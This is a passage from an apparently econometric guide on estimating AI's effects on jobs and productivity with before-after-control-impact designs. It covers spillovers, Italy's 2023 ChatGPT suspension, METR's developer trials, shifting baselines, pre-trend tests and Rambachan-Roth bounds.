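One way around the problem is to study units that did not make the decision to adopt AI themselves. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and inferred that a company had adopted AI if it advertised jobs that involved using it. They then compared adopters' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. The junior share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew. An affiliate's own prospects are less likely to have driven a decision made abroad, but a worldwide change in the industry could still both lead the parent to adopt AI and alter hiring at its affiliates.

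A waiting list deals with self-selection more directly, because everyone on it has asked for the tool. But if the company serves the most eager customers first, the people still waiting are less eager, and a milder form of self-selection remains. People may also put off work until they get access, which makes the control group less productive than it would have been without a list.

### When the effect reaches the control group

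Suppose AI removes 10 jobs from exposed occupations, and 5 of the people who lost them find work in the control occupations. Nothing else changes. Employment falls by 10 in the impact group and rises by 5 in the control group, so the BACI contrast is −10 − 5 = −15. The total effect on employment is −10 + 5 = −5. The contrast is three times the total loss, and it also overstates the loss in the exposed occupations, because each worker who moved is counted twice, once as a loss in the impact group and once as a gain in the control group.

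This is a spillover, and its direction determines the direction of the error.

| What happens | Impact group | Control group | BACI contrast | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the displaced workers move into control work | −10 | +5 | −15 | −5 |
| All of them move into control work | −10 | +10 | −20 | 0 |
| Displaced workers spend less, and control jobs go too | −10 | −4 | −6 | −14 |
| AI removes as many jobs from both groups | −10 | −10 | 0 | −20 |

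The last row has the greatest damage but zero contrast. A BACI design can't detect an effect common to both groups, because it treats any change in the control group as background. If AI-written text made people trust all news a little less, comparing heavily and lightly affected websites would not detect the effect.

Researchers can check for spillovers with payroll or tax records that track people from job to job, which would let them count the five movers and correct the −15. They can also split the control group by how closely each occupation is connected to the exposed group. If employment rises in the occupations that programmers often move into and stays flat in the others, workers have probably spilled over. This second check fails when the effect reaches every control equally. The only evidence is then the change in the total, which has all the weaknesses of a before-after comparison.

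### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority created a control group on 31 March 2023, when it found that ChatGPT broke privacy law. OpenAI cut off access from Italian internet addresses and restored it on 28 April. The decision came without warning and had nothing to do with how useful the chatbot was, so Italians did not select themselves into the group without access. The rest of Europe kept its access and had the same Easter holidays, so comparing it with Italy helps separate the effect of losing ChatGPT from the effect of the holidays.

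Several teams used the suspension as a natural experiment, meaning an event that separates people into groups for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Result for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Software releases on the code-hosting site GitHub, over 8,000 users | Austria and France | About 50 per cent less likely for two working days, among users who listed an organisation |
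| Kreitmeir and Raschky, final version | Daily GitHub activity, over 36,000 users | Austria, France and Spain | No significant change in output overall; less experienced users about 10 per cent more likely to be active for two working days |
| Bonabi and colleagues | GitHub activity over four months, 88,022 users | France and Portugal | Coding output down 6.4 per cent |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Share returns, 228 Italian firms | 228 matched firms in the EU and UK | Firms more exposed to AI did 8.7 per cent worse |
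| Bertomeu and colleagues | Earnings forecasts for 112 Italian firms | Analysts abroad covering the same firms | Analysts in Italy 10.9 per cent less likely to issue one |

The GitHub studies reach different results, even where the same two economists wrote them. The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that Italian output fell by half. That figure counts only releases, which are finished versions of a program. On a given day, 2.4 per cent of users with an organisation published one, and these users' total activity on the site did not change significantly. The 2024 paper replaced the first version and used broader measures of output. It estimated that the chance of being active on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points across all users, with a standard error of 0.8.

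Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) objected in *Beyond Code* that four working days on either side of the ban are too few, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. They compared the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. They found that novices' coding output benefits most from access, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices did better without it.

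The longer window is more informative about ordinary work, and it also provides a check, because an effect of the ban should reverse when access returns. Knowledge sharing, which the team measured by code reviews, discussions and reports of problems, rose by 9.6 per cent after the ban ended. An unrelated event in Italy could imitate a full reversal only if it started and stopped when the ban did. The evidence doesn't settle the disagreement over whether the effect on novices was positive or negative.

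All the GitHub studies also have only one exposed country. Kreitmeir and Raschky clustered their standard errors by user, not by country, so the errors don't account for shocks specific to Italy that week. They found almost no effect in two placebo tests, one with an imaginary ban a week earlier and one in the week before Easter 2022, but two placebo dates are few. Other researchers have used the suspension to study other outcomes, including Gu and Spann (2025) in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, and one unusual event in Italy in April 2023 could distort the results of all these papers.

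The share-price result compares groups of firms and reveals little about the total effect. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) classed firms as exposed if they worked in information or in professional and technical services, which measures potential use. The 8.7 per cent is the gap between exposed and other firms in Italy minus the same gap among the matched firms abroad. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly. Exposed firms may have lost value, or the others may have gained some. The paper suggests that large established firms benefited when small rivals lost a cheap tool.

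It is also unclear whether the loss of ChatGPT caused the fall. The exposed firms' shares did not recover in the two months after the service returned, which suggests that investors were reacting to the prospect of stricter regulation. France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations during the ban, so fear of regulation may have affected the control firms too, but the result was similar when the controls were all British firms.

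The comparison of analysts is the strongest of these designs. Analysts in Milan and London who cover the same Italian company face the same company news, so that news can't explain differences between the two groups. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also checked whether the ban reduced AI use among the analysts it targeted. Software that detects AI-written text showed less AI use by analysts in Italy, and the effects were larger for those whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing.

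People in Italy could easily get round the ban. Google searches there for virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from another country, jumped within days. Copilot still worked, as did the newly launched chatbots Claude and Bard. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound on the effect, while Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they made little difference. Losing a tool is also different from never having had it. People who had spent four months arranging their work around ChatGPT had to improvise for a few weeks, and employers had little reason to change their hiring plans over a suspension they expected to end.

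The results apply to the chatbots of spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed their finding on novices to ChatGPT's unreliability, citing a test in which it answered 52 per cent of 517 programming questions incorrectly. A tool with a different error rate could affect novices differently.

### When nobody will join the control group

A randomised trial should avoid self-selection, but only if people agree to go without AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble meeting this condition with software developers. In its experiments, experienced open-source developers list the tasks they intend to do, and METR randomly decides for each task whether they may use AI. In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked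 on more than 800 tasks.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the new data were unreliable. More developers had declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

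| Experiment | Change in time per task when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Withholding tasks from a randomised experiment can lower the average time saving it measures. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The average saving is 20 per cent. If the developer withholds two of the four, the average saving on the remaining eight tasks is 12.5 per cent, and if the developer withholds all four, it is zero. Randomisation is valid in each case, but the estimate applies only to the tasks that remain in the experiment.

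METR therefore thinks its late-2025 figures probably understate how much AI speeds up these developers. It thinks a larger speed-up in early 2026 is likely, mostly based on conversations with the participants, and calls the experimental data very weak evidence for the size of the change. A reanalysis supports the direction of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the kind they were withholding.

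The direction of bias from other problems is harder to determine. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some developers regardless of their views on AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

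In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI access in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and education for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a study led by the research institute RAND. Some trials let the control group use only basic internet search, while others gave it other software or human experts. One interviewee pointed out that the control group always has some technology, and that programmers had automatic code completion long before Copilot. An estimated gain from AI is therefore a gain over whatever the control group used, and readers can't compare two trials without knowing what each control group had.

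The interviewees also worried about cheating. Control patients in a drug trial can't easily get the drug, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. In classrooms and laboratories, people with access to a chatbot also pass on what they learn to people without it. Short, closely supervised trials limit both problems, but they resemble real work less.

If the control group's use is known, a simple calculation shows how much it dilutes the result:

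difference between groups = effect of using AI × (share using AI in the impact group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose using AI saves 20 minutes on a task, and 90 per cent of the impact group and 30 per cent of the control group use it. The difference in usage rates is 0.6, so the groups' average times will differ by 20 × 0.6 = 12 minutes. Dividing 12 by 0.6 recovers the 20, provided that access changes the outcome only through use and that the people whose use depends on their assigned group are typical of the rest. This requires accurate data on who used AI, so some interviewees proposed an amnesty at the end of a trial, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Others proposed preventing cheating with restricted laptops or blocked websites. Paying participants for good performance makes a trial more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

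### Remedies and their costs

When no single control tracks the impact unit, researchers can build a synthetic control from several unexposed units. They choose weights that add up to one and make the weighted average match the impact unit as closely as possible before the event. Applying the same weights to the data from after the event gives the counterfactual.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After the event |
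|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed country | 10 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Country A | 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Country B | 16 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Plain average of A and B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Three quarters A, one quarter B | 10 | 12 | 11 | 12 |

The plain average stays flat before the event, while the exposed country's figure rises and falls. A BACI contrast that uses the plain average gives (11 − 11) − (14 − 12) = −2. The weighted average matches the exposed country in all three earlier months and gives 11 − 12 = −1. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used this method, with other EU countries as the pool, to show that Italians had turned to tools for bypassing the block.

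A match over three months could easily be luck, so the method needs a long series of data from before the event. It also needs a pool of comparison units that AI has not reached. That was possible for a suspension in one country, but a worldwide release leaves no such pool, and weighting the units can't remove an effect that all of them share.

**Comparison by degree of exposure.** If no unit is free of AI, researchers can fit a line across units with different exposure, as with plots that get different amounts of fertiliser:

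change in outcome = a + b × exposure + error

Suppose employment changes by −1 per cent in an occupation with an exposure of 0.2, −2.5 per cent at 0.5 and −4 per cent at 0.8. The slope b is −5, so moving from no exposure to full exposure is associated with a 5 per cent fall in employment, and the intercept a is zero. If AI also lowers employment by 2 per cent everywhere, the changes become −3, −4.5 and −6 per cent. The slope is still −5, and only the intercept changes, to −2. A mild recession could shift the intercept in the same way, so this design, like a two-group comparison, cannot separate an economy-wide effect of AI from other economy-wide changes.

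Comparing occupations by their level of exposure also requires a stronger parallel trends assumption. Occupations at every level must have been following the same trend, and a highly exposed occupation must respond as a less exposed one would have at the same high level. A score for potential use, based on an occupation's tasks, does not depend on who chose to adopt AI, but it counts people who never use it. Actual use is closer to the cause, but measuring it brings back self-selection. Bertomeu and colleagues used three measures (industry, investors' interest in AI and mentions of AI in company calls) and got similar results from each. This suggests that the results don't depend on which of the three is used, though all three could reflect the same underlying difference between technology firms and others.

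With **randomised or delayed access**, chance decides who gets a tool or who gets it first. One of RAND's interviewees called phased roll-outs an underused opportunity, because companies often can't serve everybody at once and would lose little by working with academics on the order. The people still waiting are a fair control group if the company draws lots for the order, but not if it starts with its best customers or most willing offices. Staggered adoption needs its own methods of analysis even when the order is random.

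Randomising whole offices keeps colleagues from sharing a tool across the two groups, but it leaves far fewer independent units. Researchers can also measure spillovers by varying the share of staff who get access, say none in some offices, half in others and everyone in the rest. They then compare staff without access in the half-access offices with staff in the offices where nobody has it, and any difference is a spillover. If the control group's access is only delayed, the comparison measures only effects that appear before the delay ends, which excludes most changes in hiring or skills.

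Even well-randomised experiments can produce different results. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a roll-out at Microsoft, some field experiments that gave AI to randomly chosen developers found no significant change in the number of code changes accepted into projects, while another found a clear increase.

**An older model as the control.** People who refuse to work without AI may accept last year's version. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because the task was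 fixed, participants also could not hold back the work they most wanted AI for. But the estimate covers one step between two models on one kind of task, and leaves out everything that AI had already changed before Opus 4.6. Combining several such estimates would give the total effect only if each trial used similar people and tasks, and the tasks people bring to AI change with every model.

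## Shifting baselines: deciding what counts as "before"

When a trial's control group uses last year's model, the baseline includes whatever AI had already changed. Every BACI study involves a similar choice of what counts as "before". "Shifting baseline" covers four problems with the "before" measurements. People may have forgotten the earlier state, the measuring instrument may have changed, people may have reacted to the event before it happened, or the groups may already have been diverging.

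### Forgetting the earlier state

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the original problem in a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Fishers and marine scientists tend to take the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and judge later losses against them. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and does the same. Over a century the stocks can collapse without any generation seeing more than a modest fall.

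In *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston collected evidence that baselines shift between generations. In the upper Gulf of California, where fish stocks had fallen by at least 60 per cent in 50 years, younger fishers named about a quarter as many depleted species and fishing sites as older ones. Soga and Gaston trace the syndrome to a lack of historical data, less contact with nature and less knowledge of it. The syndrome leads people to tolerate further damage, expect less of a healthy environment and set conservation targets too low. For example, planners of a protected area on the Dogger Bank in the North Sea used only present-day data, although people had been exploiting the bank since before the sixteenth century. Low targets permit further decline, which lowers the next generation's baseline.

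Lack of data is the cause of shifting baselines most relevant to AI. Most biodiversity monitoring in Europe began late in the twentieth century, when human impacts had already reached more than half their current size. A survey of trust in the news that starts in 2026 would also start too late. Only measurements made at the time can show what the earlier state was, because memory is unreliable. A programmer who started work in 2024 may never have done the job without an AI assistant, and an older colleague may misjudge how long tasks used to take.

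### Changing the instrument

Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the measured adoption rate rose from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent. The rise came from the new wording rather than sudden adoption, because firms were now reporting AI use in marketing, administration and finance, which the old question had left out.

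A BACI contrast removes the effect of a change in survey wording only if the change shifts both groups' results by the same amount. Suppose 10 per cent of consultancies and 4 per cent of building firms report using AI under the old question, and 20 and 6 per cent do under the new one, although no firm has changed what it does. The contrast is 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points, all of it from the wording. Researchers can correct for this by asking the same firms both questions in at least one survey round, which shows how much the new wording adds in each group.

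Old and new measurements cannot overlap if a platform closes its data to researchers or a statistical office skips a round. Eurostat's series on firms' use of AI, for example, is missing a year. An instrument can also become less accurate without anyone changing it, as detectors of AI-written text do when the models generating that text change.

### Reacting early

Difference-in-differences assumes that the event has no effect before it happens, which economists call the no-anticipation assumption. This is doubtful for AI because firms often plan adoption in advance. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9 per cent of US firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans. A firm that expects an AI system in June can stop filling vacancies in January.

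Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, gives a formula for the resulting error:

true effect = BACI contrast + anticipation effect − departure from parallel trends

The anticipation effect is the change that the coming event had already caused by the baseline date. The departure from parallel trends is how much more the impact group would have changed than the control group if the event had not happened. Suppose employers leave vacancies open before a release, so that employment in exposed occupations is 3 per cent lower than it would have been without AI in the last month before the release, and 8 per cent lower a year later. The contrast gives −5 percentage points because it starts from the already reduced level. If trends were otherwise parallel, the departure is zero and the formula gives the true effect, −5 − 3 − 0 = −8 percentage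 points.

Anticipation can also make an effect look too large. Before Medicare Part D, the drug benefit for older Americans, people could put off buying medicines until their coverage began. That would make earlier spending unusually low, so the rise afterwards would exaggerate the effect. A firm that postpones software projects until its AI tool arrives distorts the baseline in the same way.

Researchers can move the baseline back to a time when nobody knew the event was coming. The two groups' trends must then stay parallel for longer, including the months when people were already reacting.

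### One series, four answers

Suppose researchers divide employment in exposed occupations by employment in control occupations, and scale the ratio to 1.00 in the first period. The ratio rises to 1.10 in the second period, returns to 1.00 in the third, and falls to 0.80 in the fourth, after AI arrives.

| What counts as "before" | Ratio expected without AI | Fall to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| The first period, or the third | 1.00 | 20% |
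| The second period | 1.10 | 27% |
| The average of all three | 1.03 | 23% |
| The third period, with its downward trend continued | 0.90 | 11% |

The 27 per cent includes a fall that happened before AI arrived. The 11 per cent is right only if the ratio would have kept falling at the same rate without AI. The arithmetic behind all of these figures is correct, but a researcher who chooses the baseline after seeing the series can more than double the estimated effect.

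*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks young American workers in AI-exposed occupations. By November 2022, their employment relative to other young workers had fallen back to about its pre-pandemic level, and it later fell below that level. The later fall therefore can't be only the end of a pandemic boom, but it could be partly the continuation of an earlier decline, since a falling series doesn't have to stop at its old level.

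Averaging over a long period makes the baseline less dependent on any one month. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses the 38 months from October 2019 to November 2022 as "before", which leaves enough job postings to study 949 occupations, compared with 607 if the window had started in July 2021. But the baseline drifted during those 38 months. The paper discloses this and argues that drift before the release cannot explain a divergence after it, which is true only if the drift stopped at the release.

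### Three candidate dates for AI

Many studies start the "after" period in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The firms and occupations being studied didn't choose that date, which avoids self-selection. But Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, call the launch a "faulty natural experiment". Although public awareness jumped that month, models' abilities had been growing for years. The length of task that models complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Unemployment risk in exposed occupations had also been rising since early 2022.

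Frank and colleagues add that employers hire according to what they expect AI to do, so no release date separates "before" from "after". Their evidence is weak, because in the experiment they cite, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities revised their beliefs but did not change their hiring plans. The objection about awareness also matters less for some outcomes. In a study of whether the public trusts what it reads, for example, a sudden jump in the number of people who know about chatbots is a large part of the event being studied.

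A firm's own adoption date is closer to the cause, but the firm chooses it. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) tries both dates on 5,414 multinational firms, some of which adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

| "Before" ends at | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own adoption of Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| November 2022, adopters against firms that never adopted | −10.1% | +6.7% |

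Copilot appears to reduce employment if the outcome is hiring and to increase it if the outcome is headcount. The eventual adopters hired heavily in 2021 and slowed down during 2022, so their earlier hiring rate is a high baseline that makes later hiring look low. Most of the people they hired stayed, which makes later headcount look high. Pre-trends are visible with either date.

Raymond and Dillon then used a date that firms had set for other reasons. All the firms already stored their code on GitHub and had regular contract reviews with it. A new tool needs approval from legal, security and purchasing staff, who already meet for these reviews. Raymond and Dillon used the date of each firm's first review after Copilot's launch in January 2023, based on the schedule as of December 2022. A year after that review, a firm was about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms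 still waiting for their review.

Raymond and Dillon also checked for anticipation. About 4 per cent of the firms without Copilot adopted it in each month before the review. That rate stayed flat as the review approached and jumped in the month of the review. Reviews that took place before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring. Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had signed the largest customers early in the calendar year, but the results did not change when Raymond and Dillon allowed firms of different sizes to follow different trends.

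For employment, a system that finishes a day's work alone may matter more than a chatbot, but its arrival has no single date. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every three months, they need nine months to get from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks. A researcher who requires a 90 per cent success rate rather than 50 per cent will choose a later date. AI use is also already widespread in the baseline. By mid-2025, 62 per cent of Raymond and Dillon's firms had Copilot, while the business versions of the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor came out only in August and October of that year. A study that uses those releases as its starting point measures what agents added to the effects of earlier assistants.

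### Treating each release as a new event

One answer is to treat each major release as a separate event, with the months just before it as its baseline.

A study of one release soon describes an old product, and people deciding on the next system usually have the previous one already. A ministry considering an agent, for example, needs to know what it would add to the chatbot its staff use. Raymond and Dillon point out that suppliers sell upgrades and new tools through the same scheduled contract reviews, so researchers could repeat their design for each wave of AI. The statistics need some adaptation because the standard method assumes that each unit experiences at most one event. Rosenkranz (2022), in *Estimating Event Studies When Units Experience Multiple Events*, developed an estimator that matches units to isolate the effect of one event among several.

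But the effects of one release may still be unfolding when the next arrives. Suppose a coding assistant lowers junior hiring by one percentage point a quarter for two years, while firms reorganise around it. Halfway through, a new model comes out that has no effect at all. A year later, hiring at the exposed firms is four points lower than on the day the new model was released, and a study of that model would wrongly attribute the fall to it. A provider can also update a model in the middle of a study, so Paskov and colleagues list versioned snapshots of models among the solutions their interviewees proposed.

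Studying each AI release separately can also miss a series of small effects. Suppose each of five releases lowers employment in an occupation by 3 per cent, and each study has a standard error of 2 points. No single result is statistically significant, yet employment falls by 14 per cent in total. Each study's baseline already includes the losses from earlier releases, just as the fishers' baseline was the stocks they found.

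Researchers can avoid that mistake by keeping one fixed early baseline and reporting, for each release, both the change since the previous release and the change since that baseline. The cumulative change is harder to attribute to AI because it includes the effects of every other shock since the baseline, but a slow accumulation will show only in that figure.

### Why passing a pre-trend test proves little

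Whichever date researchers choose, they can check whether the two groups were moving together before it, usually with an event-study plot. The plot shows the gap between the groups in each period relative to the gap in the last period before the event. If none of the pre-event estimates differs significantly from zero, the study passes the pre-trend test.

A significance test can miss a trend large enough to invalidate the result. Suppose the gap between the impact and control groups grows by 0.098 every period and AI has no effect. There is one estimate before the event and one after it, each with a standard error of 0.05. The earlier estimate lies, on average, 1.96 standard errors from zero, exactly the threshold for significance, so the test misses the trend about half the time. The later estimate is, on average, just as far from zero in the other direction, so it shows a "significant"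 effect of AI about half the time instead of the intended 5%.

Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, examined how much undetected pre-trends could distort published results. Roth found 70 papers with event-study plots in three economics journals, 12 of which had the data and estimates needed for the analysis. For each of the 12, Roth calculated the straight-line trend that a test for pre-trends would detect only half the time. In the worst case, the error from such a trend was larger than the effect the paper reported, and the 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time. None of the papers discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out.

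Keeping only results that pass the test can even make the error worse, because the estimates from before and after the event are both compared with the last measurement before it. Suppose the exposed group is slowly rising relative to the control group. The test is most likely to miss this rise when that last measurement is too low by chance, which also makes the later measurements look too high. In the worst case in Roth's simulations, keeping only the results that passed roughly doubled the bias for the first period after the event.

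Roth's sample covers only papers that journals had accepted, and the main calculations assume a straight-line trend. A trend is harder to detect before the event if it steepens over time and easier if it flattens. More data from before the event usually help. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog favours a long series because differences in trends have more time to emerge. But old data can be irrelevant. Roth notes that parallel trends before 2019 would provide no evidence for a study of COVID-19 cases.

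Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, think the test should be improved. They propose that researchers state in advance how large a pre-trend is acceptable, give no estimate if the data exceed it, and otherwise widen the confidence interval to allow for the pre-trend they found. They applied this to provinces of Vietnam that had abolished their district councils. Before the abolition, the number of agricultural advice centres in these provinces had diverged so much from the number in the comparison provinces that they did not estimate an effect on that outcome. Their procedure still assumes that a trend that was small before the event stays small after it.

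A failed test is ambiguous too. People's earnings often dip just before they enrol in job training. They may be working less because they expect the training, or enrolling because they had a bad year. Fenaroli shows that data from before the event cannot separate anticipation from trends that were never parallel.

### Bounding the effect when trends may differ

In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Rambachan and Roth (2023) replace the yes-or-no test with a range of possible effects. They assume that the groups would not have diverged much more after the event than they did before it, and include every effect consistent with that assumption.

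The invented ratio shows how. Take only the last three periods, 1.10, 1.00 and 0.80, and ignore chance error. The ratio fell by 0.10 before AI arrived and by 0.20 afterwards, so

effect of AI = −0.20 − (change in the ratio that would have happened anyway)

The parallel trends assumption sets the last term to zero. A *relative magnitudes* bound allows it to be as large, in either direction, as the largest earlier change or some multiple of that change. A *smoothness* bound starts from the earlier trend and limits how much its slope can change from one period to the next.

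| Assumption | Change without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends | 0 | −0.20 |
| At most as large as the earlier change | −0.10 to +0.10 | −0.30 to −0.10 |
| At most twice as large | −0.20 to +0.20 | −0.40 to 0 |
| The trend continues exactly | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| The slope changes by at most 0.05 | −0.15 to −0.05 | −0.15 to −0.05 |
| The slope changes by at most 0.20 | −0.30 to +0.10 | −0.30 to +0.10 |

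With relative magnitudes, the conclusion that AI lowered the ratio holds until the change without AI is allowed to be twice the earlier one. The multiple at which a conclusion fails, here 2, is its breakdown value. Readers can judge whether parallel trends is likely to be that wrong.

The smoothness bounds are less precise than they look once the first period of the series is included. The ratio rose by 0.10 before it fell by 0.10, so its slope changed by 0.20 with no AI involved. Any limit on slope changes below 0.20 contradicts the data, and at 0.20 the effect could have either sign. The relative magnitudes bounds stay the same, because the earlier rise was no larger than the fall.

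Rambachan and Roth recommend choosing between smoothness and relative magnitudes restrictions based on what drives the trends. Smoothness restrictions suit slow forces, such as long-run changes in labour supply. Relative magnitudes restrictions suit shocks that are likely to be about as large after the event as before it. Employment in AI-exposed occupations went through a pandemic, a hiring boom and a rise in interest rates within four years, so relative magnitudes restrictions are the safer choice.

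Chance error widens the ranges in practice. The guide to *HonestDiD*, a software package for these bounds, includes an estimate of how the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, changed the share of low-income childless adults with insurance. If the groups diverged after the expansion by no more than their largest earlier divergence, the confidence interval for the effect runs from 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points. If they could have diverged by twice as much, it runs from −0.1 to 8.8, so the breakdown value is just under 2.

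These bounds still assume that nobody reacted early. Fenaroli's extension relaxes this assumption, which can, surprisingly, narrow the range. Suppose that in the last three periods of the invented series, employers expecting AI caused 0.04 of the 0.10 fall before it arrived. That leaves 0.06 as a difference in trends. If the change without AI after the event was no larger than 0.06, the effect of AI lies between −0.30 and −0.18. This range is narrower than the −0.30 to −0.10 in the table because part of the apparent pre-trend was AI's own effect. The narrower range is only as reliable as the figure of 0.04, which cannot be determined from the ratio alone.

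## Gradual and staggered deployment

A BACI contrast uses a single average for the whole period after the event. Schwarz notes that this assumes the mean is stable before the event, jumps immediately after it, and is stable again at the new level. The design is therefore good at detecting large, permanent changes in the mean, and poor at detecting small changes, gradual changes and changes in variability.

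Organizations rarely adopt AI all at once. Staff take up a tool over months, and the provider may replace the underlying model during that time. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use ChatGPT, concludes that deployment continues after adoption, because firms still have to learn where the tool fits into their work.

Suppose AI lowers employment in an occupation by one percentage point a quarter relative to the control group for two years, and the loss then stays at eight points.

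| Length of the "after" period | BACI contrast | Loss in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters | −2.5 | −4 |
| 8 quarters | −4.5 | −8 |
| 16 quarters | −6.3 | −8 |

The contrast depends on when the researcher stops measuring, and after a year it is less than a third of the eventual loss. The gradual decline also makes the data look noisier than they are, because a t test treats the decline as noise. The eight quarterly values from −1 to −8 have a standard deviation of 2.4 even without chance error.

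A slow effect is hard to distinguish from a difference in trends between the impact and control groups, and the longer a researcher waits for the full effect, the more unrelated shocks affect the comparison.

### Nine years on two rivers

Smokorowski and Randall (2017), in *Cautions on using the Before-After-Control-Impact design in environmental effects monitoring programs*, had enough years of data to see how much it matters when monitoring stops. A hydroelectric plant on the Magpie River in Ontario had limits on how quickly it could raise or lower the river's flow. From 2005 it operated without those limits. The control was the Batchawana River, which has no such plant. They sampled both rivers for three years before the change and six years after it. They caught small fish by stunning them with an electric current, and counted the invertebrates that settled in bags of rocks left on the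 riverbed for about 60 days each summer.

The table shows the average difference between the two rivers (Magpie minus Batchawana). Fish biomass is log-transformed, and diversity is a transformed measure of the probability that two animals drawn at random belong to different families.

| Measure | 2002–04, before | 2005–07 | 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish biomass, fast water | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
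| Fish biomass, slow water | 0.25 | 0.01 | −0.90 |
| Invertebrate diversity | 6.5 | −9.4 | 5.0 |

Anyone who stopped in 2007 would have concluded that the new regime reduced invertebrate diversity (p < 0.001) and had no clear effect on fish (p = 0.12 in fast water and 0.49 in slow water). An analysis of only the last three years would have found a clear effect on fish in both habitats (p = 0.003) but not on invertebrates (p = 0.75).

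The delay in the fish makes biological sense because most of the sampled fish live no longer than three to five years, so a whole generation had to pass before the population showed the damage. The effect on invertebrates is more doubtful. A three-year drought began on both rivers in 2005, the same year as the change, and may not have affected them equally. By 2010 diversity was again higher in the Magpie than in the Batchawana, although the plant could still change the flow without restriction.

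Skipping years made the results less reliable. Invertebrates in the Magpie happened to be plentiful in 2006, 2008 and 2010 and scarce in 2005, 2007 and 2009. A team would have reported a significant impact on their numbers if it had sampled only in the odd years, but none if it had sampled only in the even years.

When Smokorowski and Randall left the control river out of their analysis, they found no significant change in the Magpie on any measure. When they left out the years before the change instead, they found lower fish diversity in the Magpie than in the control river. An investigator could easily have blamed the plant's new regime for this difference, although diversity had been lower in the Magpie before the change too.

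The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat separate stretches of the same river as independent. The size and timing of the shifts are more informative. Smokorowski and Randall support sampling for three years before a change, three years immediately after it, and three more some years later, with a return visit after ten years. A one-year evaluation of an AI tool would miss any effect that took as long to appear as the changes in the fish.

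### Fitting a curve instead of a step

Researchers who have measurements from many dates can estimate how the effect changes over time. In *Progressive-Change BACIPS*, Thiault and colleagues (2017) subtract the control site's measurement from the impact site's on each date, as Stewart-Oaten and colleagues did. They then fit four curves to the differences after the event and use the data to choose among them. The curves are a step, a straight line, a curve that changes quickly and then levels off, and an S-shaped curve for delayed responses.

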